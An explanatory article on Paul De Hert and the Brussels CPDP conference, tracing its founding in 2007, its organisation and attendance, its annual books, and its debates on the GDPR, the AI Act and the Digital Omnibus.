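# Paul De Hert, the CPDP conference and the European debate on AI regulation

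## Founding and organisation, from 2007

Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) is a yearly conference in Brussels where academics, regulators, companies and campaigners debate European digital law. Paul De Hert, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, founded it with colleagues from three universities in 2007 and still co-directs it. Its original subject was data protection, the body of law on how organisations may collect and use information about identifiable people. The EU's main law in that field is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The organisers later added artificial intelligence to the programme, including the AI Act, the EU regulation of 2024 that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. They renamed the conference CPDP.ai, also in 2024.

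De Hert came to the subject from criminal law. He studied law, philosophy and religious sciences from 1985 to 1992, then spent a decade on policing, video surveillance and the exchange of police information across borders, according to *Paul De Hert*, the biography on the website of his research group, Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS). He published a book on the European Convention on Human Rights in 1998 and completed his doctorate in 2000, with a thesis on how eighteenth- and twentieth-century constitutional thought holds up against modern forms of social control. He teaches criminal law in Brussels, and privacy and data protection at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where he is an associate professor.

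In an interview published in *Taking the Temperature of Tech Policy Debates in Brussels at CPDP* (Jahangir, Hendrix and Faler, 2026), De Hert dated his interest in data protection to 1990, when European states were preparing to give up checks at their shared borders under the Schengen agreements. In return, police forces gained new powers to process data and promised to apply data protection while using them. De Hert said the police were among the first to see that data protection had strategic uses, while most other people saw it as a matter of good administration with no value in court.

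### The first meetings

The first conference, "Reinventing Data Protection?", took place in November 2007. Three university centres for law and technology ran it: LSTS in Brussels, CRID at the University of Namur and TILT at Tilburg. The European Commission and two Belgian research funds supported it. *Reinventing Data Protection?* (Gutwirth, Poullet and colleagues, 2009), the book that came out of the conference, records 150 participants from universities, public administrations, companies, civil society and data protection authorities, the independent public bodies that enforce data protection law. The book's five editors came from the three centres: Serge Gutwirth and De Hert from Brussels, Yves Poullet and Cécile de Terwangne from Namur, and Sjaak Nouwt, who had worked at Tilburg.

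The organisers were responding to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000, which had made data protection a right of its own, next to the older right to privacy. They thought the relation between the two was still unsettled. De Hert and Gutwirth had already proposed a way to distinguish them. In their account, privacy law mostly prohibits intrusion by the state and others, and so makes the individual opaque to power. Data protection law mostly accepts that governments and companies will process information, and makes them transparent by requiring them to account for what they do and allowing the people concerned to check it. Under this scheme, a ban on bugging a bedroom would fall under privacy, while a right to see and correct one's police file would fall under data protection.

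Other contributors to the book criticised particular weaknesses in the existing rules. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher at LSTS, argued that the law's focus on personal data missed the real danger, because companies and governments could act on statistical profiles of people without necessarily processing personal data. She wanted people to have the right to see these profiles and contest their use. Lee Bygrave and Dag Wiese Schartum pointed out that consent is often a formality, and asked whether people might give or withhold it collectively. Christopher Kuner attacked the system under which the EU approves foreign countries as safe destinations for data. He counted 78 candidate countries and calculated that approving them all would take 130 years.

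De Hert remembers the meeting as a reversal of roles, in which Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EDPS, who oversees the EU's own institutions), and other pioneers of the field taught the academics what data protection was. In his account, they cared more about its principles and philosophy than about the exact meaning of each rule. De Hert was speaking almost twenty years later and was unsure even of the year, so the 2009 preface is the better source for dates and numbers. The written record supports his memory of Hustinx's involvement. Hustinx contributed a chapter on data protection authorities to the first book, and the 2010 programme lists him for the concluding notes.

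There was no edition in 2008. The second took place on 16 and 17 January 2009, according to *CPDP 2009*, Vrije Universiteit Brussel's project record. Gutwirth wrote the announcement, which Depreeuw forwarded to a mailing list (*CPDP2009*, 2008). He promised twelve panels and more than 60 speakers, with profiling as the main topic, and said the aim was to connect policymakers, academics, practitioners and activists. Six of the panels would recur every year and bring news from European and national institutions, North American governments and law firms. The other six would cover current topics, including electronic voting and social networks.

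De Hert meanwhile looked after the conference's public side. In a post on the conference blog, *CPDP and the 3rd European Data Protection Day*, De Hert (2008) wrote that he and his fellow "dull academics" had asked a creative team to organise a Pecha Kucha night, an evening of short talks by artists, designers and policymakers. He also complained that nobody had told him the date of Data Protection Day early enough, and offered to move the 2010 conference back by a week. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that started the day, marks it on 28 January. The 2010 conference opened on 29 January, the morning after its own Pecha Kucha night.

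By then two more institutions had joined: INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI) in Germany. In its official history, CPDP dates both arrivals only to the years after the founding. *An Element of Choice* (2010), CPDP's programme for the third edition, lists both among the five organisers, so they had joined by January 2010.

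That same month De Hert and Gutwirth set out their aims for the project in an essay for *The European Data Protection Day* (2010), a Vrije Universiteit Brussel booklet for the public events. They hoped to bring together everyone with responsibility for data protection and to build an "(interpretive) community" around its principles. They wrote that the members of that community already shared a vocabulary and a method but responded differently to the same problems, and that only many more conferences would show whether they could agree on common responses.

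### Who founded it

The official history credits the founding of CPDP to research groups at three universities and names no individual. But CPDP's 2023 programme, *Ideas That Drive Our Digital World*, lists De Hert as "Director and Founder" and calls him "our dear founder" in the preface. A curriculum vitae on the website of HPNLU, an Indian law university, also calls him "the founder" of the conference.

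Early documents suggest that the conference had several founders. Gutwirth had founded and still led LSTS, the Brussels group among the three organisers. De Hert had been a member since November 2003, according to researchportal.be's *Paul De Hert*. Gutwirth is named first on the 2009 book, and he sent out the call for the conference's second edition. Poullet and de Terwangne worked at the Namur centre, and in 2010 Poullet hosted the panel of experts on revising the EU's data protection directive. Ronald Leenes of Tilburg and Isabelle Oomen wrote a chapter for the first book on what students think about privacy. For the 2010 edition, Leenes hosted a panel on identity and, with Bert-Jaap Koops, selected the speakers for an evening of research presentations. The organising committee that year had eight members, including Daniel Le Métayer of INRIA, Michael Friedewald of Fraunhofer ISI and three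 people from Brussels cultural and outreach bodies.

De Hert sat on that committee, gave the opening address in 2010, pushed for the link with Data Protection Day and acted as responsible publisher of the booklet. Describing the beginning, he says that "we" started organising, so "co-founder" is the accurate word for 2007. He has stayed in charge longer than the others. In 2023 he was still a director and still helped to choose the programme. By then Gutwirth sat on the scientific committee but did not direct the conference or choose its panels, and Poullet was on none of its committees.

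The 2023 edition, with some 90 panels, gives some idea of how far the conference could manage without De Hert, who was on sabbatical and travelling that year. Other people held the managing posts. Bianca-Ioana Marcu, the managing director, and Thierry Vandenbussche, who ran arts and events, signed the preface in his place. Dara Hallinan, a legal academic at FIZ Karlsruhe in Germany, was programme director, and 17 coordinators, eight of them from LSTS, looked after the panels. De Hert kept his seat on the core programming committee and had the welcome address on the first morning.

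### How it is run

The conference's legal organiser is Privacy Salon, a non-profit association. De Hert, Rosamunde van Brakel and Ulrich Seldeslachts founded it in 2014 to inform the public, policymakers and industry about privacy and the social effects of new technology. It drew on the experience and contacts of LSTS, CPDP and LSEC, a European network of security professionals. One of its stated aims is to promote Brussels as Europe's centre of knowledge on privacy and data protection. Privacy Salon handles the conference's administration and arts programme, and enforces its code of conduct. A separate Oversight Committee hears complaints and can recommend sanctions, but Privacy Salon has the power to refuse people entry.

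The academic side has its own directors and committees, listed in CPDP's *Organisation 2025*. De Hert and Hallinan were the directors that year, with Vandenbussche and Jonas Breuer of Privacy Salon as management directors. De Hert, Hallinan, Breuer and Carissa Anderson, also of Privacy Salon, formed the core programming committee, which chose the panels. An extended committee had five more members, including Leenes and Luca Belli, who directs the Latin American edition from Rio de Janeiro. In 2026 Barbara Lazarotto was conference director. She told Jahangir and colleagues that much of the work was balancing speakers from industry, universities and government, and dealing with panels whose topics overlap.

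De Hert told Jahangir and colleagues that a scientific committee also supports the conference. In 2025 it had 23 members. Most were professors, but it also included Marit Hansen, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, and Gus Hosein, who heads the campaign group Privacy International. Some members also helped run the conference. De Hert directed it and chose its panels, and Leenes and the American law professor Dennis Hirsch sat on the extended programming committee.

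In 2010, members of the scientific committee hosted six of the eleven panels in the main programme. Outside bodies now design most sessions. On the first day of the 2023 edition, Microsoft, the European Commission and the digital rights network EDRi each organised a panel. So the programming committee now shapes the programme mainly by selecting and amending other people's proposals. De Hert said in 2026 that the political scientists among his colleagues had encouraged this shift from an academic conference to a platform that academics organise for everyone with a stake in the subject.

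### A panel proposal for 2027

A hypothetical university research centre wants to hold a panel at the conference's twentieth edition, in 2027, on what should happen when a data protection authority and an AI regulator both investigate the same chatbot.

The centre could apply from 15 September 2026, when CPDP opened its call for panels to research organisations, public bodies and civil society groups. The company behind the chatbot could not have applied this way, because the call refers for-profit organisations that want to organise a panel to the sponsorship page or to the organisers directly.

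The centre can propose a debate, a roundtable, a workshop or a less conventional format. It can also ask for a place in one of the dedicated tracks. The natural choice here is the track on supervisory authorities, which the Dutch data protection authority co-curates. The curators want concrete experience, including failures, rather than general appeals to cooperate, so a panel on an actual joint investigation would suit them better.

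Suppose the centre names four law professors as speakers, three of them from Belgium. Under the call, panels should be balanced, multidisciplinary and diverse in geography, culture and gender, so this line-up is weak in at least two respects, discipline and geography. The deadline for proposals was 30 November, and applicants are due to hear the result on 6 December. In those six days the programming committee can accept the panel, accept it subject to changes, or decline it. It might ask the centre to replace two of the professors with an engineer who has tested chatbots and an official from a regulator outside Belgium.

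If the centre agrees, its panel can appear in the preliminary programme on 14 December. The centre then has two months to find the engineer and the official, far longer than the committee has to judge the idea. The panel's final composition is due by 15 February 2027, about three weeks before the conference in March.

Better speakers would not guarantee a proposal a place, however. The committee reserves the right to decline a proposal for breaking the rules or for any other reason related to its quality or suitability for the conference. Applicants can work towards the requirements on balance, but the committee judges suitability. Its core had four members in 2025. For 2027, the organisers are adding a team of early-career researchers to help curate the programme.

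## Growth while the GDPR was made, and the annual books, 2009 to 2018

The European Commission proposed the GDPR on 25 January 2012, the day the fifth CPDP opened in Brussels. *Safeguarding Privacy in a Connected World* (2012), the Commission paper that introduced the reform, bears that date. Both events fell in the week of Data Protection Day, which may explain the coincidence. The package included a regulation to replace the EU's 1995 data protection directive and a new directive on data in policing. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while each state has to turn a directive into national law.

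Neither text could take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, agreed on it. They adopted the GDPR in 2016, so for four years the conference met each January while its main subject was still under negotiation.

### The reform on the programme

Before the 2012 edition, CPDP announced several panels on the reform. Its speakers included Hustinx, members of the European Parliament and Françoise Le Bail, who headed the Commission's justice department. At the conference, Walter van Holst presented the digital rights network EDRi's first comments on the regulation within two days of its publication, according to EDRi's *Data Protection Week 2012* (2012).

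The most disputed provision was the "right to be forgotten", which would let people have data about themselves erased. *Reading Reding* (2012), a report from the conference by the technology news site The Register, describes Marisa Jimenez, a privacy counsel at Google, bristling at details of the proposal but often declining to answer the audience. Her colleague Peter Fleischer, who had been expected to attend, made his case in a blog post instead. He called the right a political slogan and said it led people to expect they could delete whatever others had written about them. Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, answered at the conference that Google's appeal to freedom of expression was "a bit of a perversion".

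Regulators had the opposite complaint, that the Commission had weakened its earlier drafts. Christopher Docksey, a director at the EDPS, told The Register that he regretted the lack of stricter rules on sending data abroad and of mandatory powers for data protection authorities. He thought the worst gap was police access to privately held data. Hustinx made a similar criticism in March, calling the regulation "a huge step forward" but the proposals on law enforcement disappointing (The Register, 2012).

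By the next edition, the argument had moved to Parliament, where Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member responsible for the regulation, published a draft report on 8 January 2013 with some 350 amendments. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2013) thought they would make the rules even stricter for business. CPDP's programme for that year, *Reloading Data Protection* (2013), lists a discussion of the report two weeks later between Albrecht, the centre-right member Marielle Gallo, Kostas Rossoglou of the European consumer organisation BEUC, and Le Bail.

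Companies had their own sessions in 2013. Yahoo and Ericsson spoke on how the rules would affect their business, and Microsoft joined a panel that De Hert co-hosted on the regulation. Privacy officers from banks and insurers debated whether consistent compliance across Europe and the United States had "ceased to be a realistic hope". In the health sessions, one panel's organisers worried that the draft's wording on consent might cause trouble between doctors and patients. If the law presumed that a patient was too dependent on a doctor to consent freely, the doctor would need another legal ground for using the patient's data.

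CPDP's *Reforming Data Protection* (2014), the next year's programme, lists two main panels on the reform. The first, "Fixing the last bugs", covered technical problems, with speakers from the software industry, the EDPS and a law firm. The second discussed who was pushing the reform forward and who was delaying it. Its speakers included Le Bail, a Greek diplomat, the Polish data protection commissioner and the campaign group Privacy International. Other sessions covered two narrower disputes. Medical and historical researchers feared that strict consent rules would obstruct their work. Employers and unions discussed a clause that left workplace data to national law, which might preserve the differences between countries' rules that the regulation was supposed to end.

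The question about delay was fair. Parliament voted on its position that spring, but by September the Council had agreed only on the parts dealing with data sent outside the EU, as Peers (2014), a scholar of EU law, reported. The Court of Justice had moved ahead of both on the right to be forgotten, referring to it obliquely in its Google Spain judgment of May 2014, which interpreted the old directive.

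These programmes show that the people writing the law regularly met its critics at CPDP, often on the same panel, but not whether the panels changed any clause. Albrecht, Le Bail and the companies had many other places to meet in Brussels, and they had already published most of the positions they brought to the conference.

### Before and after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from American internet companies. CPDP had held a panel on much the same danger five months earlier. Its organisers warned that a US law, the FISA Amendments Act, authorised political surveillance of foreigners and seemed to target data they kept in the cloud. The speakers included Caspar Bowden, an independent privacy advocate who sat on CPDP's scientific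 committee, and Paul Nemitz, the Commission's director for fundamental rights.

In January 2014 De Hert chaired a panel on the EU's response to PRISM. Bowden and Nemitz returned for it, joined this time by Alex Joel of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The panel's first question was whether the EU had any power to legislate on the matter. In his welcome that year De Hert wrote that the reactions to Snowden had shown that "privacy matters".

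### Attendance

CPDP publishes its organisers' figures for most editions. They count registrations in some years and guests or attendance in others. The table adds the plans for 2011 from CPDP's *Full programme available* (2010), because the archive has no entry for that year.

| Edition | Participants | Panels (some years include workshops) | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 185 on the first day, 158 on the second | 11 in the main programme | not given |
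| 2011 | not given | 12 planned | over 150 planned |
| 2012 | 692 attended | 25 | 237 |
| 2013 | 650 guests | 46 | 237 |
| 2014 | 841 guests | 60 | 343 |
| 2015 | over 1,000 registrations | 70 | 415 |
| 2016 | 929 registrations | 80 | 343 |
| 2017 | 1,024 registrations | 78 | 383 |
| 2018 | 1,110 registrations, over 1,000 attended | 85 | 420 |
| 2019 | 1,289 registrations, over 1,100 attended | 90 | 440 |
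| 2020 | 1,401 registrations, over 1,300 attended | 84 | over 400 |
| 2021 (online) | over 1,300 attended | 85 | over 500 |
| 2022 | over 1,400 attended | 92 | over 450 |
| 2023 | over 1,400 registrations | 90 | over 450 |
| 2024 | 1,367 guests | 89 | not given |

In the three years with counts of both registrations and attendance, at most 7 to 15 per cent of those who registered did not attend. At that rate, about 900 people probably attended in 2017, when there were 1,024 registrations. The more detailed figures are less reliable. For 2014, Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *CPDP2014* gives 850 participants, close to CPDP's 841, but only 234 speakers against CPDP's 343. The archive entry for 2018 also repeats the website statistics for 2016, including a busiest day of "Wednesday 27 January", although 27 January fell on a Saturday in 2018.

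Attendance at the conference clearly grew several times over during the 2010s and then levelled off at around 1,400. The GDPR must have drawn people, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. Attendance fell slightly in 2013, at the height of the parliamentary debate, and registrations kept rising after the law was adopted. Snowden's disclosures may have contributed to the 29 per cent jump in 2014, though the organisers also added 14 panels that year.

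A more consistent explanation is that other institutions began to bring their own panels. CPDP noted in 2012 that new groups, including the Technical University of Berlin and the University of Amsterdam's information law institute, had approached it to set up sessions. Five institutions had organised the 2010 edition. By 2016, 20 academic centres in the EU, the United States and elsewhere supported the conference, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Each new panel added several speakers to the crowd. In 2017 there were 383 speakers, equal to more than a third of all registrations.

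### The annual books

Every edition from 2007 to 2023 led to a book, 16 in all. Springer published the volumes for the editions up to 2016, and Hart, a legal publisher in Oxford, took over with the 2017 edition. Only De Hert has edited all of them. Gutwirth and Leenes each worked on 12, Gutwirth up to the 2019 edition and Leenes from 2010 to 2021. Poullet was a regular editor in the early years. Van Brakel joined for the 2016 edition and Hallinan for the 2019 one, and Hideyuki Matsumi, Diana Dimitrova and Eleni Kosta joined over the two most recent volumes.

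The books consist of papers, so speaking on a policy panel does not automatically lead to a chapter. CPDP issues a call for papers, and the authors it selects present their work in academic sessions. In 2013, for example, Gabriela Zanfir of the University of Craiova in Romania presented a paper in which she argued that the law should rely less on consent and more on "suitable safeguards". It became a chapter in that year's volume, for which the organisers had adopted separate publication guidelines. Junior scholars apply through the same call, and from 2014 they could also win a best-paper prize funded by Google.

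### A chapter on two courts

The first volume opens with a 43-page chapter by two of its editors, De Hert and Gutwirth (2009), on a question the field still debates. *Data Protection in the Case Law of Strasbourg and Luxemburg* starts from the limits of data protection law, which, unlike criminal law, generally does not prohibit things. People do not own the data about them and in many cases cannot stop others from processing it. This follows from De Hert and Gutwirth's earlier distinction between privacy and data protection.

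The distinction matters in court because judges long approached data through privacy. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies a 1950 convention that protects private life but does not mention data protection, so someone who complains to it about a file must first show that the file concerns private life. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets EU law, which under the 1995 directive covered any information about an identifiable person, private or not.

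Suppose a shop records when its staff start and finish work. An employee might struggle to argue that these times are part of her private life, but data protection law does not require her to. Because the record is about her, the shop must have a legitimate purpose for it and let her see and correct it. If judges treat data protection as only a part of privacy, she could lose those guarantees when the information seems too ordinary to be private.

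The EU Charter offered a solution by giving data protection its own article. The chapter's subtitle, "Constitutionalisation in Action", refers to data protection's rise from technical legislation to a fundamental right, which judges can use to test other laws.

If data protection mostly allows processing, as De Hert and Gutwirth say, it is a strange sort of fundamental right, since such rights usually limit what governments may do. In the CPDP book for the 2016 conference, Bart van der Sloot asked in the title of his chapter whether data protection is "really a fundamental right". De Hert had already returned to the problem in *The Right to Protection of Personal Data*, where the subtitle of De Hert (2015) questions whether the right is "incapable of autonomous standing" in the EU's basic documents.

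The question also reached the Court of Justice, in a case about a 2006 EU directive that made telecommunications companies store data about their customers' communications for criminal investigations. Austria's constitutional court, with more than 11,000 applicants before it, asked whether Strasbourg's case law on private life could influence the meaning of the Charter's separate right to data protection. Advocate General Cruz Villalón advised the court in December 2013, before it ruled. *Opinion of Advocate General Cruz Villalón* (2013) concentrated on whether the directive was proportionate and compatible with the Charter, which he said would make a specific answer to the Austrian question unnecessary.

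CPDP held a debate on the case the following month. The moderator, Andreas Krisch, was one of the Austrian applicants. In April 2014 the court struck down the directive.

Legal scholars have since cited De Hert and Gutwirth's chapter, but its influence on judges is much harder to establish. The Austrian court raised the same issue three years after the chapter was published, but any careful lawyer would have noticed it from the Charter's two separate articles.

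### Did the books help to create a discipline?

According to De Hert's biography at LSTS, his own research group, the annual books have a "massive readership" and have helped create data protection law as an academic discipline. The biography refers to sales, quotations and downloads but gives no figures.

The readership claim therefore remains unproven. The claim about the discipline is more plausible, as long as "contributed" is not taken to mean "founded". Data protection law already had specialists before 2007. Joseph Cannataci and Jeanne Pia Mifsud Bonnici published an article called "Data protection comes of age" in 2005, seven years before CPDP called its fifth edition "Coming of Age". The first CPDP volume could draw on scholars such as Bygrave and Kuner because they were already working in the field.

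Because the series was annual, a doctoral student with a paper on consent or profiling could count on a regular call for papers, an audience that included regulators, and a chance of publication with an established legal or academic press. Tilburg University lists the 2009 chapter, *Data protection in the case law of Strasbourg and Luxemburg*, as peer-reviewed, which matters for academic careers. Over the same years, however, the GDPR gave universities, law firms and companies reasons to hire people who knew data protection, so the field would probably have grown a good deal without the books.

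## Artificial intelligence on the programme, 2017 to 2026

AI became a topic at CPDP because it needs data. Companies and public bodies were profiling people and making decisions about them by computer long before the EU had a law on AI. Data protection law covered both practices whenever the data concerned an identifiable person. Hildebrandt warned about statistical profiles at the founding conference.

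Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

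Suppose a bank's software refuses loans and a clerk signs off every refusal without looking at the file. The bank might argue that these decisions are not "solely" automated and that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

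Training large language models is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, under which organisations should collect data for specified purposes and use no more than they need. Developers gather as much text as they can, for uses they cannot list in advance. They cannot ask everyone named on the web for consent, so they usually rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal ground. If someone asks them to erase data, there may be no single record to delete, because the information is spread across the model.

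### From intelligent machines to CPDP.ai

CPDP's first edition with an AI theme was "The Age of Intelligent Machines" in January 2017. The conference returned to the subject in January 2020 with "Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence", which also became the title of that year's book. Less than four weeks after the 2020 conference, the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses. The AI Act later took the same approach.

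The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after that year's conference, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Only two main editions of CPDP took place during the negotiations: "Data Protection & Privacy in Transitional Times" in May 2022 and "Ideas That Drive Our Digital World" in May 2023. The organisers had twice put the GDPR reform in the conference's title while it was being negotiated, but they gave the AI Act no such prominence until it was finished. The Council gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the renamed CPDP.ai opened.

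In their welcome letter for that edition, De Hert and Vandenbussche began by explaining that the conference had moved because its old venue had decided to concentrate on its cultural programme. They explained the new name only by saying that they drew inspiration "from the pulse of the times". They invited participants to navigate "the tumultuous waters of AI governance" towards a more equitable digital future, and added that privacy and data protection were becoming ever more important. They took no position on any particular rule and did not mention the AI Act.

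The panels were more specific. The 2024 programme lists one by BEUC on how consumers could enforce the AI Act and obtain redress, one by the University of Grenoble on generative AI under the GDPR and the new Act, and one by the EDPS on open-source AI. Europol's network of data protection experts organised another on AI in policing. The University of Turin ran a competition in conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The International Association of Privacy Professionals asked whether chief privacy officers would become chief AI officers. That was partly a question about jobs, which helps explain why a conference full of privacy professionals took up AI so readily.

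By 2025 attention had moved to supervision. LSTS announced a panel with Nathan Genicot and Thiago Moraes on the authorities that enforce the AI Act and on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Alessandra Calvi, Anastasia Karagianni and Maciej Otmianowski held a workshop on involving people in the assessment of algorithms that affect them.

De Hert shares the workshop's concern. He told Jahangir and colleagues in 2026 that participation was the weakest part of data protection, and that there were no clear laws on it, even for impact assessments. This is only slightly overstated, since the GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned when they assess a risky use of data, but only "where appropriate".

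### The 2026 edition

The organisers counted 81 panels and 47 workshops in 2026 (CPDP, 2026). *Europe’s digital crossroads* (2026), a report by the policy news service Digital Watch, gives a total of about 150 panels, which probably includes workshops and other events. It classes 33 of these as data protection, 26 as AI, 12 as the Digital Omnibus, 10 as digital sovereignty and 7 as the protection of children. Two years after the conference changed its name, AI accounted for about one session in six, and data protection was still the largest subject.

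The new name has been slow to catch on. The 2026 programme is headed "CPDP Conference 2026", and "CPDP.ai" now appears mainly on the venue map. The organisers have, however, called for chapters for a conference book entitled *Data Protection, Privacy and Artificial Intelligence*.

In an academic session on erasure, Stephanie von Maltzan proposed that developers keep a "shadow" copy of a language model alongside the one that answers users. When someone makes a valid request for erasure, the developer makes the shadow copy unlearn the data. At the next scheduled update, the shadow copy replaces the model in use. This would spare developers from altering a live model at every request, although the person would have to wait for the update. The proposal also depends on a method of unlearning that really removes the data, which is difficult because a model's data points affect one another.

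Other sessions covered ways to reuse data protection methods. The French university Cnam took part, and its *CPDP Conference 2026* (2026) describes proposals to build explainable AI systems by designing them around data protection rules from the start. Panels on fundamental rights impact assessments, which the AI Act requires for some uses of high-risk systems, discussed how far organisations could draw on the similar assessments they already make under the GDPR.

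De Hert, Vandenbussche, Breuer and Lazarotto signed the welcome letter in CPDP's 2026 programme, *Competing Visions, Shared Futures*. The letter does not mention AI by name. It concentrates on the tenth anniversary of the GDPR and on the pressure to loosen regulation "in the name of competitiveness and innovation". The four signatories put "simplification" in quotation marks, which may indicate some scepticism, but they asked only for "serious engagement from all sides" and neither supported nor opposed any proposed change to the law.

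### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act (on access to data from connected products) and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a claimed saving of €5 billion by 2029.

Its supporters argue that overlapping laws cost businesses money without protecting anyone better. The Commission also wants to reduce "consent fatigue", the weariness people feel from clicking through repeated cookie banners. Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign affairs and trade minister, said the Council's version would "simplify and streamline the EU's digital rulebook" while maintaining high standards of privacy (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

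Critics at CPDP called the package deregulation under another name. Their most serious legal objection concerned the definition of personal data, because the GDPR applies only to data that meet that definition. The Commission wanted to amend the GDPR to say that information about a person is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it.

A hospital might replace its patients' names with codes, keep the key and send the records to a company that trains medical AI. The hospital could still identify the patients. If the company had no realistic way of doing so, the proposed wording would not treat the records as personal data for the company, and it would owe the patients no duties under the GDPR. The company would avoid a good deal of paperwork, but the patients would lose the right to ask what it holds about them and would depend on its assurance that it cannot identify them.

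The Commission based its wording on a recent judgment of the Court of Justice. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, Hustinx's second successor as head of the EDPS, told Jahangir and colleagues that the Commission had moved too suddenly and that the change could undermine the court's earlier case law. He remembered six months between the judgment and the proposal, but the gap was less than three, from September to November 2025, which strengthens his point.

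Wiewiórowski thought the package's proposals on scientific research were very good and that those on cookies could work with some adjustment. He believed the GDPR needed no general review and that its principles should stay as they were. He also objected to giving the Commission a larger role in making data protection rules.

A second argument was about evidence. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), reporting on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, notes that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment. The study concluded that the package would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used GDPR requests for access to their data to defend their rights at work.

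Officials from DG Connect, the Commission's digital department, answered this criticism on a CPDP panel. As De Hert summarised it for Jahangir and colleagues, they argued that an estimate of costs is only one part of EU rulemaking, a long process based on dialogue with interested parties. He thought the argument had some weight, but was careful not to say that he agreed with it. Dialogue can tell officials which rules companies find burdensome, but it is less useful for finding out what employees or patients would lose, because few of them take part.

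De Hert himself objected to how the Commission had prepared the package. He said the debate should have started earlier and in the open, and accused European companies of negotiating through political back doors instead of coming to his conference. He called the episode "a bad chapter in the history of rulemaking of Europe". This criticism is much stronger than anything in the welcome letter, but it still concerns procedure.

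Participants disagreed about the quality of the debate. Cnam praised the range of views on the Omnibus. A first-time visitor from the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a network of consumer groups, was less impressed. In TACD's *A festival for digital policy nerds* (2026), the visitor wondered how much anyone could learn from "a 14th panel" of people who all agreed that simplification meant deregulation. The complaint carries some weight because consumer groups mostly share the panellists' opinion. The visitor preferred BEUC's panel, where campaigners, the Commission and the EDPS openly disagreed.

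Oliver Marsh of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was not sure that the panels were all having the same discussion, because some went through the package article by article while others discussed whether EU lawmaking was failing altogether. Digital Watch came away from the conference asking whether companies would really "scale up overnight" if the EU removed the rules. Neither side had settled that question, and the economic case for the package depends heavily on the answer.

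### Where the package stands

The AI part moved fastest. Parliament and the Council agreed on it before the 2026 conference, and Parliament approved it in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The agreement also bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. In July, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry found the simplification drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

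The data part, which includes the GDPR, is still under negotiation. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The table follows White's account in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Narrow the definition | Keep the definition and add standards for pseudonymised data, such as coded records |
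| AI training | Make it easier to use personal data | Clarify the legal ground, and allow some use of sensitive data with safeguards |
| Cookies | Ask for consent less often | List cases that need no consent, such as measuring audiences and keeping devices secure |
| Reports of cyber incidents | One entry point for the whole EU | Entry points in each member state |

The critics have won the Council over on the definition but not on AI training. Rudl (2026) sums up the result in the title *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (more AI training, less data protection). Opposition to the training rules extends beyond campaigners. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at the business law firm Morrison & Foerster, argued that the Commission's original version would create more problems than it solved.

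Talks between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to the campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has now paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

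The Omnibus will therefore probably still be under debate at the next conference, in March 2027. In its call for panels, CPDP asks what will come next as the EU reopens parts of its data protection framework. On AI, it asks "what kind of AI development should we pursue?" as regulation, business models and the effects on society change. It also asks whether oversight can keep pace with police use of AI and facial recognition. Finally, it asks which protections must be kept despite strong pressure to loosen them, but does not name any.

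### Traceable effects

CPDP could have influenced AI policy by putting subjects on the agenda, by bringing officials and their critics together, or by changing the text of a law. Only the meetings between officials and critics are well documented.

Judging by the dates, CPDP probably did not set the agenda for AI regulation. Its 2020 edition came before the White Paper, but Ursula von der Leyen had promised in July 2019, before she became Commission president, to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. CPDP discussed the Omnibus six months after the Commission had published it, and De Hert himself complained that the discussion came too late. The conference may have had more effect on its own community, since its AI themes and calls for papers gave data protection lawyers a reason to write about AI, though many would presumably have done so anyway.

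There is much better evidence that CPDP brought people together. On 25 January 2024, in the month when the conference used to take place, it held a one-day Data Protection Day event with the EDPS and the Council of Europe. CPDP recorded more than 900 registrations, and about 600 people attended the nine panels. At the 2026 conference, Commission officials defended the Omnibus in front of its opponents, and Wiewiórowski warned in his closing address that constantly patching digital laws could recreate the confusion that simplification is supposed to remove.

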